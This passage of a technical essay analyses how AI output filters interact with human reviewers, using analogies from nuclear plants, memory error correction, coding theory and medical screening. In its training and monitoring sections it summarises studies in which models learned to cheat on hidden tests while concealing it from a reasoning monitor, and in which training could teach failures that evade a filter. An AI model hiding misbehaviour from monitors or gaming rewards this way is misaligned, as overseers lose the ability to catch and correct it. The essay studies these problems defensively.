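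Wu and colleagues also describe how improving one of two models that feed a third can hurt the third model. This happens if the improved model makes the same predictions as the other, because the third model loses the extra information it had been using. A corrector that combines the scores of two filters could likewise get worse if developers improved one filter by making it agree with the other.

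### Training a model behind a filter

If developers leave a filter on during training, it can also affect the model that produces the outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give answers that earn high rewards. The reward developers assign to blocked answers therefore affects what the model learns.

If the system replaces each blocked answer with a safe one before it calculates the reward, the model gets no penalty for the failures the filter stops. In a common training method that Wang and colleagues describe, a model answers each prompt several times and learns from the differences in reward, so a prompt provides no learning signal if all its answers get the same reward. With eight answers per prompt and a 2% chance that each one fails, about 15% of prompts produce at least one failure. If a filter replaces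 60% of the failures, only about 6% of prompts produce one that affects the reward.

The gap might not become obvious until developers remove the filter. Suppose training eliminates three quarters of the failures that the filter misses and none of those it stops. In the running example, the number of failures reaching reviewers would fall from 80 to 20 a day, and the model would seem much safer. Without the filter, 140 a day would reach them. This is close to a worst case, because a model that learns to avoid some failures will probably avoid similar ones too.

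Developers could instead penalise the model for every blocked answer. The model would then have a reason to avoid the failures the filter stops, but it could also earn more reward by failing in ways the filter doesn't detect. Suppose this training cuts the model's failures from 200 a day to 100, and the filter stops 10 of them, down from 120. More failures would then reach the reviewers, 90 a day instead of 80, even though the fall in blocks would make the training look very successful.

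Researchers have seen a strong form of this effect with monitors that read a model's reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of bad behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues as part of the evidence that access to this reasoning often makes monitoring much better and that training pressure can change what the reasoning reveals.

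In one of their experiments, Anwar and colleagues trained a small language model to write programs that passed visible tests while a monitor found nothing wrong in its reasoning. They then selected a version that often cheated by writing programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. It cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. Because the researchers set out to produce concealment and picked a version that showed it, this result indicates how bad the problem can get but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

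A monitor can lose information even when nobody trains the model to evade it. Anwar and colleagues also trained a larger model to reason more briefly, which makes it cheaper to run. An AI judge rated how complete and understandable its reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of difficult science questions. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports a similar loss in a specially trained version of an open model, gpt-oss-20b. This version sometimes completed side tasks without mentioning them in its reasoning, even when it wasn't told to hide anything. Shorter reasoning explained part of the difference from the original model on some tests, but a gap remained when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length.

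At least some of this damage is reversible. Anwar and colleagues developed a second stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. The reward depends on how much more likely the model is to give an answer after the reasoning that preceded it than, on average, after the other reasoning it wrote for the same prompt. This stage doesn't use the monitor, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade. It also limits how much the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, which discourages the model from developing a private code.

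After this stage, the model cheated on 26.6% of problems, down from 86.3%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating. The monitor raised false alarms on 3.9% of the other programs, up from 2.9%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85 problems in 100 to about 17, mostly because the model cheated less. At the original rate of cheating, the monitor's better catch rate would still have left about 54 undetected. Without the constraint, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on about a fifth of the other programs.

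The method was less successful at reversing the fall in the judge's ratings caused by brief reasoning. It recovered about 56% of the fall on the science questions and 24% on competition mathematics, while keeping most of the savings in length. These results suggest that developers can recover some of a monitor's signal without collecting new examples of failures, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

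### When filtering improves training

Some filters improve training. Wang and colleagues review methods that remove uninformative prompts from reinforcement learning. A model learns nothing from a prompt it always gets right or always gets wrong, so one early method discards such prompts after the model has answered them. Newer methods use past results to predict which prompts are worth trying. One of these, MoPPS, performs nearly as well as an approach that tests many more answers.

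The same logic suggests that losing easy failures may cost a corrector less than the raw count implies. Suppose developers train an AI corrector with this method and let it judge each known failure eight times. As with the reviewers in the earlier example, it catches easy failures 95% of the time and hard ones 57.5% of the time. If c is the chance that it catches a given failure, the chance of getting both right and wrong judgements in eight attempts is

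1 − c⁸ − (1 − c)⁸

An easy failure has about a 34% chance of providing a useful training case, and a hard one about 99%. The 120 easy failures therefore provide about 40 useful cases a day, and the 80 hard ones about 79. A filter that removes all the easy failures cuts failures by 60% but useful cases by only a third.

This calculation favours the filter in two ways. It covers only failures, but the corrector also has to learn not to block safe outputs. It also assumes that the corrector already catches nearly all the easy failures and will keep catching them without practice. If later training makes it worse at this, people may not notice until the filter breaks.

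Wang and colleagues advise relaxing this kind of selection when the predictor is poorly calibrated or is given unfamiliar cases, or when wrongly discarding a case could be catastrophic. They also say that required measures such as safety logging should not depend on whether a model predicts they will be useful.

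## How other layered control systems handle hidden failures

Nuclear plants, computer memory, communication links and internet services have for decades relied on layers that block or repair a fault before anyone behind them can see it. Each field has its own way of keeping information that these layers would otherwise remove. Some of these methods suit AI safeguards better than others, partly because AI safeguards, unlike protections against worn hardware, may face deliberate attempts to get around them.

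### Nuclear and industrial plants

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents, argued that defence in depth can hide errors from the people running a plant. When designers ensure that no single fault can cause an accident, most single faults have no effect that operators notice. A valve can remain closed or a switch worn for months while other layers compensate. Further faults can build up in the meantime, so that several layers are already out of action when an ordinary disturbance occurs.

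James Reason, who compared safety layers to Swiss cheese, drew a related distinction between active and latent failures after studying disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Active failures are errors by front-line staff that do harm immediately. Latent failures, which he later called latent conditions, are earlier decisions that do no harm until a local trigger combines with them to breach the defences. A poor maintenance schedule is a typical example.

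The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had a near miss of this kind in February 1983. Two circuit breakers in series carried the power that held up the control rods of its first reactor. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop into the core and shut the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in a bulletin to other plants that, in some designs, an automatic signal triggered only one of a breaker's two release mechanisms, while the manual switch triggered both.

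On 22 February, while staff were starting up the reactor, water levels in the steam generators fell and the protection system signalled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later an operator, reacting to the water levels, shut the reactor down by hand. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the plant's event reports, the investigation focused on why the operator had shut the reactor down and missed that the breakers had failed. Staff restarted the reactor. On 25 February both breakers failed again, and this time operators took 25 seconds to shut it down.

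The computer's printout of events had recorded the first failure. *Salem Restart* (Dircks, 1983), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, reports that the company recognised the failure only on 26 February, when NRC inspectors' questions led staff to re-read the printout. Because the manual shutdown had worked, nobody had asked whether the automatic one had. The NRC later estimated that each event had about a 0.23% chance of ending in core damage, assuming a 10% chance that the operators would fail to step in.

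Earlier warnings included a breaker on Salem's second reactor that failed in a test in August 1982 and one that failed during a real shutdown in January 1983, when the other breaker in the pair still shut the reactor down. Staff cleaned and lubricated the mechanisms, but the work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so it got no quality review. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* notes that the NRC and the manufacturer had already received reports of single breakers failing in this way. Such a failure removes the plant's safety margin without causing an accident, so it is easy to treat as a routine repair.

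Salem's regular tests didn't reveal the problem either. Every two months, staff tested the automatic release on each breaker, which was the mechanism that stuck. Every week, they also opened the breakers using the other mechanism. Dircks lists overly frequent operation among the possible causes of the wear, so the tests may have contributed to it.

Before the reactor could restart, the NRC required a formal procedure for reviewing every shutdown to determine what caused it and whether the equipment had worked as designed. The protection system was also changed so that an automatic signal operated both release mechanisms. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lightning Strikes Twice* reports that the NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then.

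A team that adopted the same rule for AI outputs would ask, for each failure a reviewer catches, whether the filter should have stopped it. Even counting the catches each day would help. In the earlier example, reviewers who have settled into 3.5-minute checks catch about 40 failures a day when the filter works and about 101 when it doesn't. Someone who tracked that number would probably notice within a day that the filter had stopped working, while someone who treated each catch as a routine success might not.

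Regular tests limit how long a hidden fault can last. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between tests, it lasts half the interval on average. The broken filter in this example lets through 59 more failures a day than a working one, so each breakdown would let through about 885 extra failures with monthly tests and about 30 with daily tests.

The interval between tests matters more when two layers can fail silently. Suppose each layer fails at a low rate λ and staff test both every T days. The chance that both are down t days after a test is about λ²t², which averages λ²T²/3 over the interval. Doubling the interval quadruples this average. Testing the layers alternately, as Salem did with its two breakers, reduces the average for a given T to 5λ²T²/24. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but Salem's breakers did not, as they shared a mechanism and poor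 maintenance.

An automatic layer can also hide a failure from people, the reverse of what happened at Salem and a closer parallel to a filter ahead of reviewers. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) cites China Airlines Flight 006, whose crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure in 1985, became disoriented and lost control as the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet.

The comparison with plants is weakest on what counts as a fault. Whether a breaker has opened is a matter of fact, but people can disagree about whether an AI output is a failure, and a filter can get gradually worse without breaking. A plant also has few enough unplanned shutdowns to investigate every one, while an AI team that catches dozens of failures a day would probably have to investigate a sample.

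### Computer memory

Computers that need reliable memory store extra check bits with their data, commonly 8 for every 64 bits of data. Each check covers a different selection of bits, so if one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one, and the hardware flips it back. If two bits flip, the hardware can detect the error but not locate it, so it reports an uncorrectable error, which may crash the program or the machine.

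When hardware corrects a single-bit memory error, the correction is invisible to programs, but the memory controller can log the error and its location. Operators use these logs because corrected errors tend to cluster in failing parts. Records from large data centres show that a memory module with corrected errors is much more likely than others to have an uncorrectable one later. Most such modules still don't fail soon, so operators must weigh the cost of replacing a part against the risk of a crash. They can also stop using the affected area of memory.

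Many machines also scrub their memory, which means they read through it in the background and repair single flips before a second one hits the same block of data. If flips arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour in each block, and the machine scrubs every T hours, the rate of double errors per block is about λ²T/2, so scrubbing twice as often halves it.

Some newer memory chips correct errors internally before the controller receives the data. Unless the chip also reports how many errors it corrected, the controller receives clean data until there are more errors than the chip can repair. The chip can also add errors. If two bits flip, a code that can repair only one may mistakenly flip a third, which leaves the next layer with three wrong bits. An output filter that rewrites suspicious answers could similarly turn an obvious failure into a less obvious one.

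A filter's log could give the same kind of warning. In the running example, the filter stops 60% of failures. If blocked outputs rose from 120 to 180 a day and the filter's performance hadn't changed, the model would be producing 300 failures a day, and 120 of them would be reaching reviewers. The catch rate alone would not show this increase, because it would still be 60%.

However, repeated memory errors often share a physical cause at a known location. AI failures may share a user, a topic, a type of prompt or nothing at all, and developers would have to find out which groupings predict serious escapes. A corrected memory bit was also definitely wrong, at least when only one had flipped, whereas a rise in blocked outputs could consist of false alarms. Finally, a memory error log is useful without the stored data, but a log of blocked outputs loses much of its value without the text.

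### Communication codes

Coding theory quantifies how much a later layer gains when an earlier one reports its uncertainty. A sender adds redundant symbols to each message so that the valid sequences, called codewords, differ in many places. The *minimum distance* of a code is the smallest number of places in which any two codewords differ. The simplest code with a minimum distance of 5 sends one bit five times, so its only codewords are 00000 and 11111.

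Suppose someone sends 00000 and the receiver marks four symbols as unreadable. Engineers call these marked losses *erasures*. The one remaining 0 is enough to identify the message. But if interference silently changes three symbols and 00111 arrives, a decoder that chooses the nearest codeword will wrongly choose 11111. This decoder can correct at most two silent errors.

In general, a code with minimum distance d can recover from any combination of e silent errors and s erasures if

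2e + s < d

A silent error counts twice because it moves the received sequence one step away from the right codeword and can also move it one step closer to a wrong one. An erasure only removes one of the positions where the two codewords differ. With a distance of 5, a decoder can therefore repair four erasures, two silent errors, or one silent error and two erasures. Marking a correct symbol as an erasure also uses up one of the four erasures the decoder can repair.

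Decoders do better still if they receive a confidence score for each symbol, which engineers call a soft decision. Suppose that, in the five-bit code, three symbols look like 1s with 60% confidence each and two look like 0s with 95% confidence each. A decoder that receives only the 1s and 0s takes a majority vote and chooses 1. But if the two messages were equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, the three weak readings favour 1 by about 3.4 to 1 (1.5³) and the two strong ones favour 0 by 361 to 1 (19²), so together they favour 0 by about 107 to 1. On links with ordinary random noise, soft decisions typically give the same reliability with about 2 decibels less signal power, a reduction of more than a third.

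Likewise, an output filter that passes an output without comment reduces everything it detected to a yes or no. An ideal reviewer who also sees the filter's score can't do worse on average, because the reviewer could always ignore the score.

Marking doubtful outputs could substantially reduce both escaped failures and checking time. Suppose the filter in the running example still stops 120 failures but also marks 500 of the 9,880 outputs it passes as doubtful, and that these include 60 of the 80 remaining failures. Under Lijo's checking model, with the same costs as before, the best checking time is about 17 minutes per marked output, and only about 2 of those 60 failures escape. The failure rate among the unmarked outputs is about 0.2%, too low to justify checking them, so all 20 of their failures escape. The total is 22 escapes a day instead of 40, and checking takes about 140 hours instead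 of 580. Reviewers could use some of the saved time to check a random sample of unmarked outputs and find out whether failures there are that rare.

These figures assume that the scores are reliable. Communications engineers can measure the noise and calculate how far to trust each symbol, but a filter's scores may be badly calibrated, and an attacker may look for failures that the filter scores as safe. A real reviewer may also defer too much to a reassuring score, as Lijo's AI reviewer did when its prompt understated the error rate.

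The figures of four erasures and two errors also don't apply to AI filters. A decoder can replace missing symbols because the sender built a known relationship among all the symbols. AI answers have no such relationship, so a reviewer can't reconstruct a blocked answer from those around it.

### Planned outages at Google

Google's Chubby service helps programs on many machines coordinate, for example by agreeing which machine is in charge. It also became popular as a directory for finding other services. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* reports 61 outages in a sample of 700 cell-days, where a cell-day is one group of Chubby servers running for one day. Of these outages, 52 lasted less than 30 seconds and hardly affected most applications. The other nine amount to about one every 78 cell-days.

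Google also ran a global version with copies in distant locations, and its outages were so rare that teams began building services that couldn't work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways users could see. In response, Google's engineers deliberately take the service down in any quarter when no real failure has brought its availability below target, so teams discover unsafe dependencies soon after creating them.

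Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in its guide to running reliable services, explains that users come to rely on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised. It therefore advises providers, "Don't overachieve". For instance, a service with a target of 99.95% availability can be down for about 65 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If it has been down for only five, its users may not know whether their own systems could cope with the full 65.

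Faults also stay hidden in rarely used backups. "The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems" describes the code that transfers control to a new server, which runs far less often than the rest of the system, as "a rich source of interesting bugs". Reviewers behind a very good filter are in some ways like that code, since they seldom handle a serious failure.

Switching off an output filter is riskier than switching off Chubby. In the example with 3.5-minute checks, an hour without the filter would let through about four failures instead of fewer than two, if failures arrive evenly through the day and nobody tells the reviewers that the filter is off. That may be acceptable for rude replies but not for working cyberattacks. A Chubby outage also reveals a dependency by breaking the dependent service, while a failure that slips past a reviewer may produce no signal. Seeded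 failures, like the false threat images that airports show their screeners, are a safer way to test reviewers' dependence on the filter.

### Guards who rely on each other

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to people. After the attacks of September 2001, American nuclear sites began deploying more security guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that more guards could produce less security, for three reasons:

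- Common-mode error, in which an added component can disable all the others. For guards, the danger is that one of the new recruits is working for the attackers.
- Social shirking, in which each guard does less because others are there to do the job.
- Overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels better protected takes more risks.

Shirking is the closest parallel to a reviewer who checks less behind a filter. To illustrate it, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objects that the team's total effectiveness collapses only because this assumption subtracts a fixed amount. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the total rises higher and never collapses. The table gives the chance that at least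 one guard succeeds, assuming that the guards succeed or fail independently at their reduced effectiveness.

| Number of guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

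Bunn thought a multiplicative model was more plausible, since many sites used large guard forces and their operators evidently didn't believe that six guards were useless. He added that larger numbers can make guards more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. No public data showed how strong any of these effects were, though Bunn thought mock attacks could provide some. Even those data might understate shirking, because guards know when they are in a drill.

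Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. Security fell in the simulation when managers kept hiring guards faster than they could supervise them, which made infiltration more likely. Shirking mainly wasted effort, although it also made the infiltration problem worse. The simulation tests whether Sagan's argument is consistent, but it contains no measurements of real guards. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, and that Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job.

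That last objection applies to filters too. A filter and a reviewer are rarely interchangeable, and a fixed classifier can't become less strict just because a reviewer comes after it. But a developer who counts on the reviewers may set the filter to block less, and the reviewers may count on the filter and check less. Overcompensation corresponds to the earlier case of a developer who trusts a filter enough to release a riskier model.

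### Mathematics, operating data and analogy

The lesson that a filter should pass on its scores and reasons has a mathematical basis. More information can't make an ideal decision-maker worse on average, and the coding results show how much a simple mark can help when the structure of the problem is known. The test-interval calculation is also mathematical, but its answer for two layers depends on whether they fail independently. These results don't show that people will use a score well.

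Operating data support using memory logs to predict worse faults. Chubby's outage counts are measurements, but the evidence that its planned outages helped is Google's own account of its experience, with no controlled comparison. Salem is a documented case in which one layer's success hid another's failure, which shows that this can happen but not how often. All of this evidence comes from other kinds of systems, so a developer would still need to check in its own records whether a rise in blocked outputs predicts serious escapes.

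The idea that reviewers behind a filter will reduce their effort as Sagan's guards do is only an analogy, and the size of the effect is unknown even for guards. Experiments on people who work with AI are better evidence of how large it is for reviewers. Rasmussen's argument is more useful here as a reason to look for hidden faults than as a prediction of how many there will be.

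## Choosing what the filter does with the outputs it catches

A filter that detects 120 failures a day can delete them, store them, hold them for a reviewer, mark them or rewrite them. It can also use its scores to let low-risk outputs skip review. Reviewers may therefore see very different outputs even when their filters are equally accurate. The table shows what they would see in the running example.

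| What the filter does | Outputs reviewers see | Failures among them | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Blocks 120 failures, with or without a record | 9,880 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Holds 120 failures in a separate queue | 120 held, 9,880 others | 120 held, 80 others | 100% held, 0.8% others |
| Marks 120 failures and passes them on | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Rewrites 120 failures into safe outputs | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
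| Clears 5,000 safe outputs to skip review | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
| Blocks 120 failures and clears 5,000 safe outputs | 4,880 | 80 | 1.6% |

### Blocking, with and without a record

Blocking and discarding an output stops the failure immediately and adds no work for reviewers. Nobody has to read the harmful text, and it can't leak because no copy is kept. But the later layers learn nothing from the failures the filter catches, and if the filter blocks a safe output by mistake, nobody can find the mistake and correct it.

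If the filter keeps a record of what it blocks, users get the same protection and reviewers still see a failure rate of 0.8%, but developers can label the blocked outputs later. This avoids most of the selective-labels problem. But developers have to store sensitive text securely, and somebody has to read some of it, though no user is waiting while they do.

Even a filter that stores no text should count the outputs it stops. Jeon's *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release check for industrial monitoring software that passed for about two weeks without running all its tests. In the run he recorded, a database wasn't ready, so neither of the two tests for false alarms ran, and only six of the eight consistency tests did. The program marked the four missing tests as unavailable and looked for violations only in the tests that had produced a result. It found none and reported a pass after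 just 48 seconds, because much of the work had been skipped.

The repaired check compared the number of tests that ran with the number that should have run, and added a third result, "unable to determine", which counted as a failure. The next build failed on the same six of eight tests that had been passing. Jeon recommends trying such checks on an input where every test fails to run, because an input where everything works will never expose the problem. His account covers one private system, not an AI filter, but others could easily make the same mistake.

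Suppose the reviewers in the running example run short of time and label only 4,000 of the 9,880 outputs they receive. If a dashboard treats unlabelled outputs as safe, reported failures will fall by about 60% although nothing has improved. To prevent this, the dashboard should compare the number of outputs the model produced each day (10,000) with the number blocked (120) plus the number labelled, and show any shortfall as undetermined.

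### Holding doubtful outputs for review

A filter that holds an output keeps it from the user until a reviewer decides. Reviewers can then release safe outputs caught by mistake, and every decision provides a label. But users have to wait, the system must store the text, and reviewers read a high concentration of harmful material. At 15 minutes each, 120 held outputs a day take 30 hours of work. If reviewers wrongly release 5% of them, six failures that blocking would have stopped reach users. Holding is therefore worthwhile only if the filter makes enough mistakes for reviewers to correct, or if the labels are valuable.

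Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, compared simple blocking with a related tiered design in which a model does the reviewing. They put Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, in front of a small language model and tested the system on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals. The simple filter blocked every prompt that Jev gave at least a 50% chance of being harmful. The tiered version blocked prompts at 90% or above and let through those below 30%. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer and Jev judged it.

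The tiered version refused 4.0% of the safe prompts, compared with 10.8% for the simple filter, but it answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts instead of 2.4%. Most of this difference came from the more lenient blocking threshold. With the tiered version's thresholds but no review of answers, the system would have refused 1.6% of the safe prompts and answered 6.5% of the harmful ones. Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13. One of the researchers read those 13 and found that six were safe.

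A better-tuned simple filter did as well or better. When the researchers raised its threshold until it also refused 4.0% of safe prompts, it answered 4.6% of the harmful ones. With all its thresholds tuned, the tiered version answered 3.9%, but that small advantage may not hold up. In a separate test, the researchers tuned both designs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The two performed identically, and the best tiered setting used no review.

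The study had no human reviewers. Jev handled both stages, so they probably shared blind spots. Jev also judged each answer without seeing the prompt, which may explain why it blocked an answer about staging a massacre for a TV show that the simple filter would have allowed. The results are based on whether the system answered, and an answer to a harmful prompt isn't always harmful. The researchers checked 40 such answers from the unprotected model, and six were safe.

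A second review is more likely to help if the reviewer has information the filter didn't have, so human reviewers should see the prompt and the surrounding conversation as well as the output.

### Passing on a mark, a score or a reason

A filter can also mark the outputs it catches and pass them on to reviewers. This hides nothing from later layers and adds almost no delay, and coding theory shows how much it can help to know where an error may be. Reviewers still have to read every failure, so marking doesn't reduce their exposure to harmful material. The main risk is that they rely on the mark, and especially that they treat unmarked outputs as already checked.

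Some measurements of this risk come from mammography. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 British screening readers judge 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median catch rate on those 14 fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, and they fixated on points in the images slightly less often.

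This may not be entirely due to deference. In another 14 cases, the AI had wrongly marked a healthy patient. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases when using the AI, up from 21% without it. If they had obeyed the marks, they would have done worse. They may have become less willing to recall patients in general, which would also explain part of the drop in detection.

The same proportional drop in the running example would cut reviewers' catch rate on the 80 unmarked failures from 80% to 44%. Even if reviewers stopped all 120 marked failures, about 45 failures would escape, compared with 40 without the filter. The test set contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening does, so this example illustrates the danger and is not a forecast.

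*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) also found that a reassuring mark had more influence than an alarming one. It compared two readings of 758 mammograms, with and without AI. After seeing the AI's results, the radiologists changed 168 judgements from suspicious to healthy, and about a third of those changes were wrong. They changed only six from healthy to suspicious. One reason for the imbalance is that the AI flagged far fewer cases than the radiologists did, so they had more opportunities to withdraw a suspicion than to add one.

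Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with a supposed AI system. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% when the system's suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated and 12 of its 40 suggestions in the main test were wrong. The first 10 cases had all come with correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

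Giving reviewers a reason may help them more than giving only a verdict. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which six radiologists followed deliberately altered advice in 36.1% of cases. The figure fell to 17.8% when they also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. But the heatmap session came last and used the same images, so familiarity may have contributed to the drop.

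Asking reviewers to decide before they see the mark had a much smaller effect in that study. They changed a correct first judgement to match wrong advice in 33.9% of cases. The first judgement is still worth saving, because it lets developers measure how often the mark changes a decision and whether the change is right.

Developers should measure what reviewers do with an output as well as how they classify it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors who had classified a case correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer might recognise an output as dangerous and release it anyway because the filter gave it a low risk score.

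People don't always defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a person), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

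Developers also have to decide how many outputs to mark. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib's group advises companies to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. The group also warns against adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

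### Rewriting the output

A filter that rewrites an output can give the user a safe answer instead of a refusal, and reviewers may have less harmful text to read. But the user has to wait for the new version, and if the system passes on only that version, later layers lose the evidence that a failure occurred.

Suppose the filter rewrites the 120 failures it catches, and 30 of them remain failures in more polite language. Reviewers then see 110 failures in 10,000 outputs. If they catch 80% of the 80 the filter missed but only 40% of the 30 it reworded, 34 failures escape. If the filter had blocked all 120 and reviewers still caught 80% of the ones it missed, 16 would have escaped.

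Rewriting is safest for narrow, checkable changes, such as removing a phone number. If the filter has to change what an answer says, reviewers should get both the original and the rewritten version. Blocking an agent's command and asking the agent to try again is usually better than rewriting the command, because a small change can have unexpected effects.

### Letting low-risk outputs skip review

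Clearing safe outputs is the only option here that makes failures more common in the reviewers' queue. Users receive cleared outputs sooner, and fewer private conversations reach a human reader. In the running example, reviewers have half as much to read, although a larger share of it is harmful. The danger, again, is that the filter may clear failures by mistake.

If the filter clears 5,000 safe outputs and no failures, Lijo's checking model predicts that reviewers will spend about 11.5 minutes on each remaining output. Total checking time would fall from 1,340 hours a day to 960, and about 20 failures would escape, half as many as with no filter. But that reduction in escaped failures would disappear if the filter wrongly cleared 20 of the 200 failures.

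The visual experiments suggest a smaller benefit. On the same logarithmic scale, doubling the failure rate would raise the reviewers' catch rate by three to six percentage points. Wrongly clearing as few as 7 to 14 failures a day would then cancel the gain.

Clearing also combines well with blocking. If the filter blocks 120 failures and clears 5,000 safe outputs, the checking model again predicts that about 20 failures will escape, with about 570 hours of work. Blocking alone takes about the same time and lets 40 failures through.

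Failures become common in what reviewers see only if the filter clears a great many safe outputs. Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that removing half the cases from a screening programme would raise the share with disease only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. In the running example, a filter would have to clear 9,600 safe outputs before failures made up half of what reviewers saw.

When a very high share of the outputs sent to reviewers are harmful, reviewers can wrongly flag more of the harmless ones. In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists read images from a group of women, half of whom had cancer. Without AI, they caught 81% of the cancers but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women. The radiologists who had originally read the same images in ordinary screening caught 61% and cleared 98%. The original readers were different people and had more information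 about each patient, so the share of cancers may not explain the whole difference.

Even with a cautious threshold, a filter can clear outputs by mistake. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated a system in which eye photographs that the AI judged negative skipped review, using a threshold meant to catch 99% of cases. For diabetic retinopathy, doctors would have had to read only 7% to 8% of the images, but the share of cases detected fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. For blocked retinal veins, detection didn't change. It may therefore be safe to let a filter clear outputs when checking for one type of failure but not another.

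The simulation reused judgements the doctors made while reading every image, so it couldn't show whether they would have done better with a richer mix. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

Missed cases can grow faster than the work saved. In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026) used a small model to select which crop photographs to send to a more specialised model. With a threshold that cut the second model's work by 13.2%, the system missed 2.6% of damaged crops. With a higher threshold, it cut the work by 22.6% but missed 7.1%.

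Low-risk outputs can also get a lighter check instead of none. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled systems in which one person read every case and AI replaced the second human reader for some patients. These systems would have reduced workload by 37% to 44% and missed at most one cancer that routine double reading found.

Whether a filter's mistakes in clearing outputs are acceptable depends on how good the review it replaces is. In the earlier test of Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands and human testers missed 86%. According to Hyrax, the classifier's block rate stayed steady over a long session. Anthropic says auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. If reviewers mostly approve by habit, removing them from low-risk decisions may do little harm, but this comparison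 wouldn't justify replacing reviewers who catch 80% of failures.

### Which failures to block and which to review

The choice for each output depends on how likely it is to be a failure and how much harm it would do. Suppose that blocking a safe output costs its user an hour, and that holding an output costs 15 minutes of review and delay. Reviewers catch 95% of held failures and release all held safe outputs. An escape costs 21 hours, as in the earlier examples. If p is the chance that an output is a failure, the expected costs in hours are

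- block: 1 − p
- hold for review: 0.25 + 1.05p
- release without review: 21p

Blocking has the lowest expected loss when p is above about 37%, releasing when it is below about 1.3%, and holding in between. For a severe failure with 100 times the loss, holding is best between about 0.01% and 0.7%, and the filter should block anything above that. Developers should replace these losses with their own estimates, but the general pattern will remain.

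A filter should therefore block an output at once if the possible harm is severe or irreversible, even if the output is probably safe, and especially if it would trigger an action that takes effect before a reviewer could respond. It should also block less serious outputs that are almost certainly failures. It should hold outputs when either wrongly blocking or wrongly releasing them would cause serious problems, the user can wait, and reviewers have time to examine them properly. If more outputs qualify than reviewers can handle, the developer needs to block or release some of them, because hurried review won't catch 95%.

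Other outputs can go to ordinary review, with a mark if tests show that reviewers use it well. A filter should clear outputs only for types of failure where someone has measured how often it clears bad outputs by mistake.

### The minimum record

For every output that it blocks, holds, marks or rewrites, a filter should keep five things:

- The original output, with the prompt that led to it, so that people can judge it later and developers can train on it.
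- The filter's score, so that developers can check whether scores match actual failure rates and estimate the effect of a different threshold.
- The rule or category that fired, so that they can see which types of failure are becoming more common.
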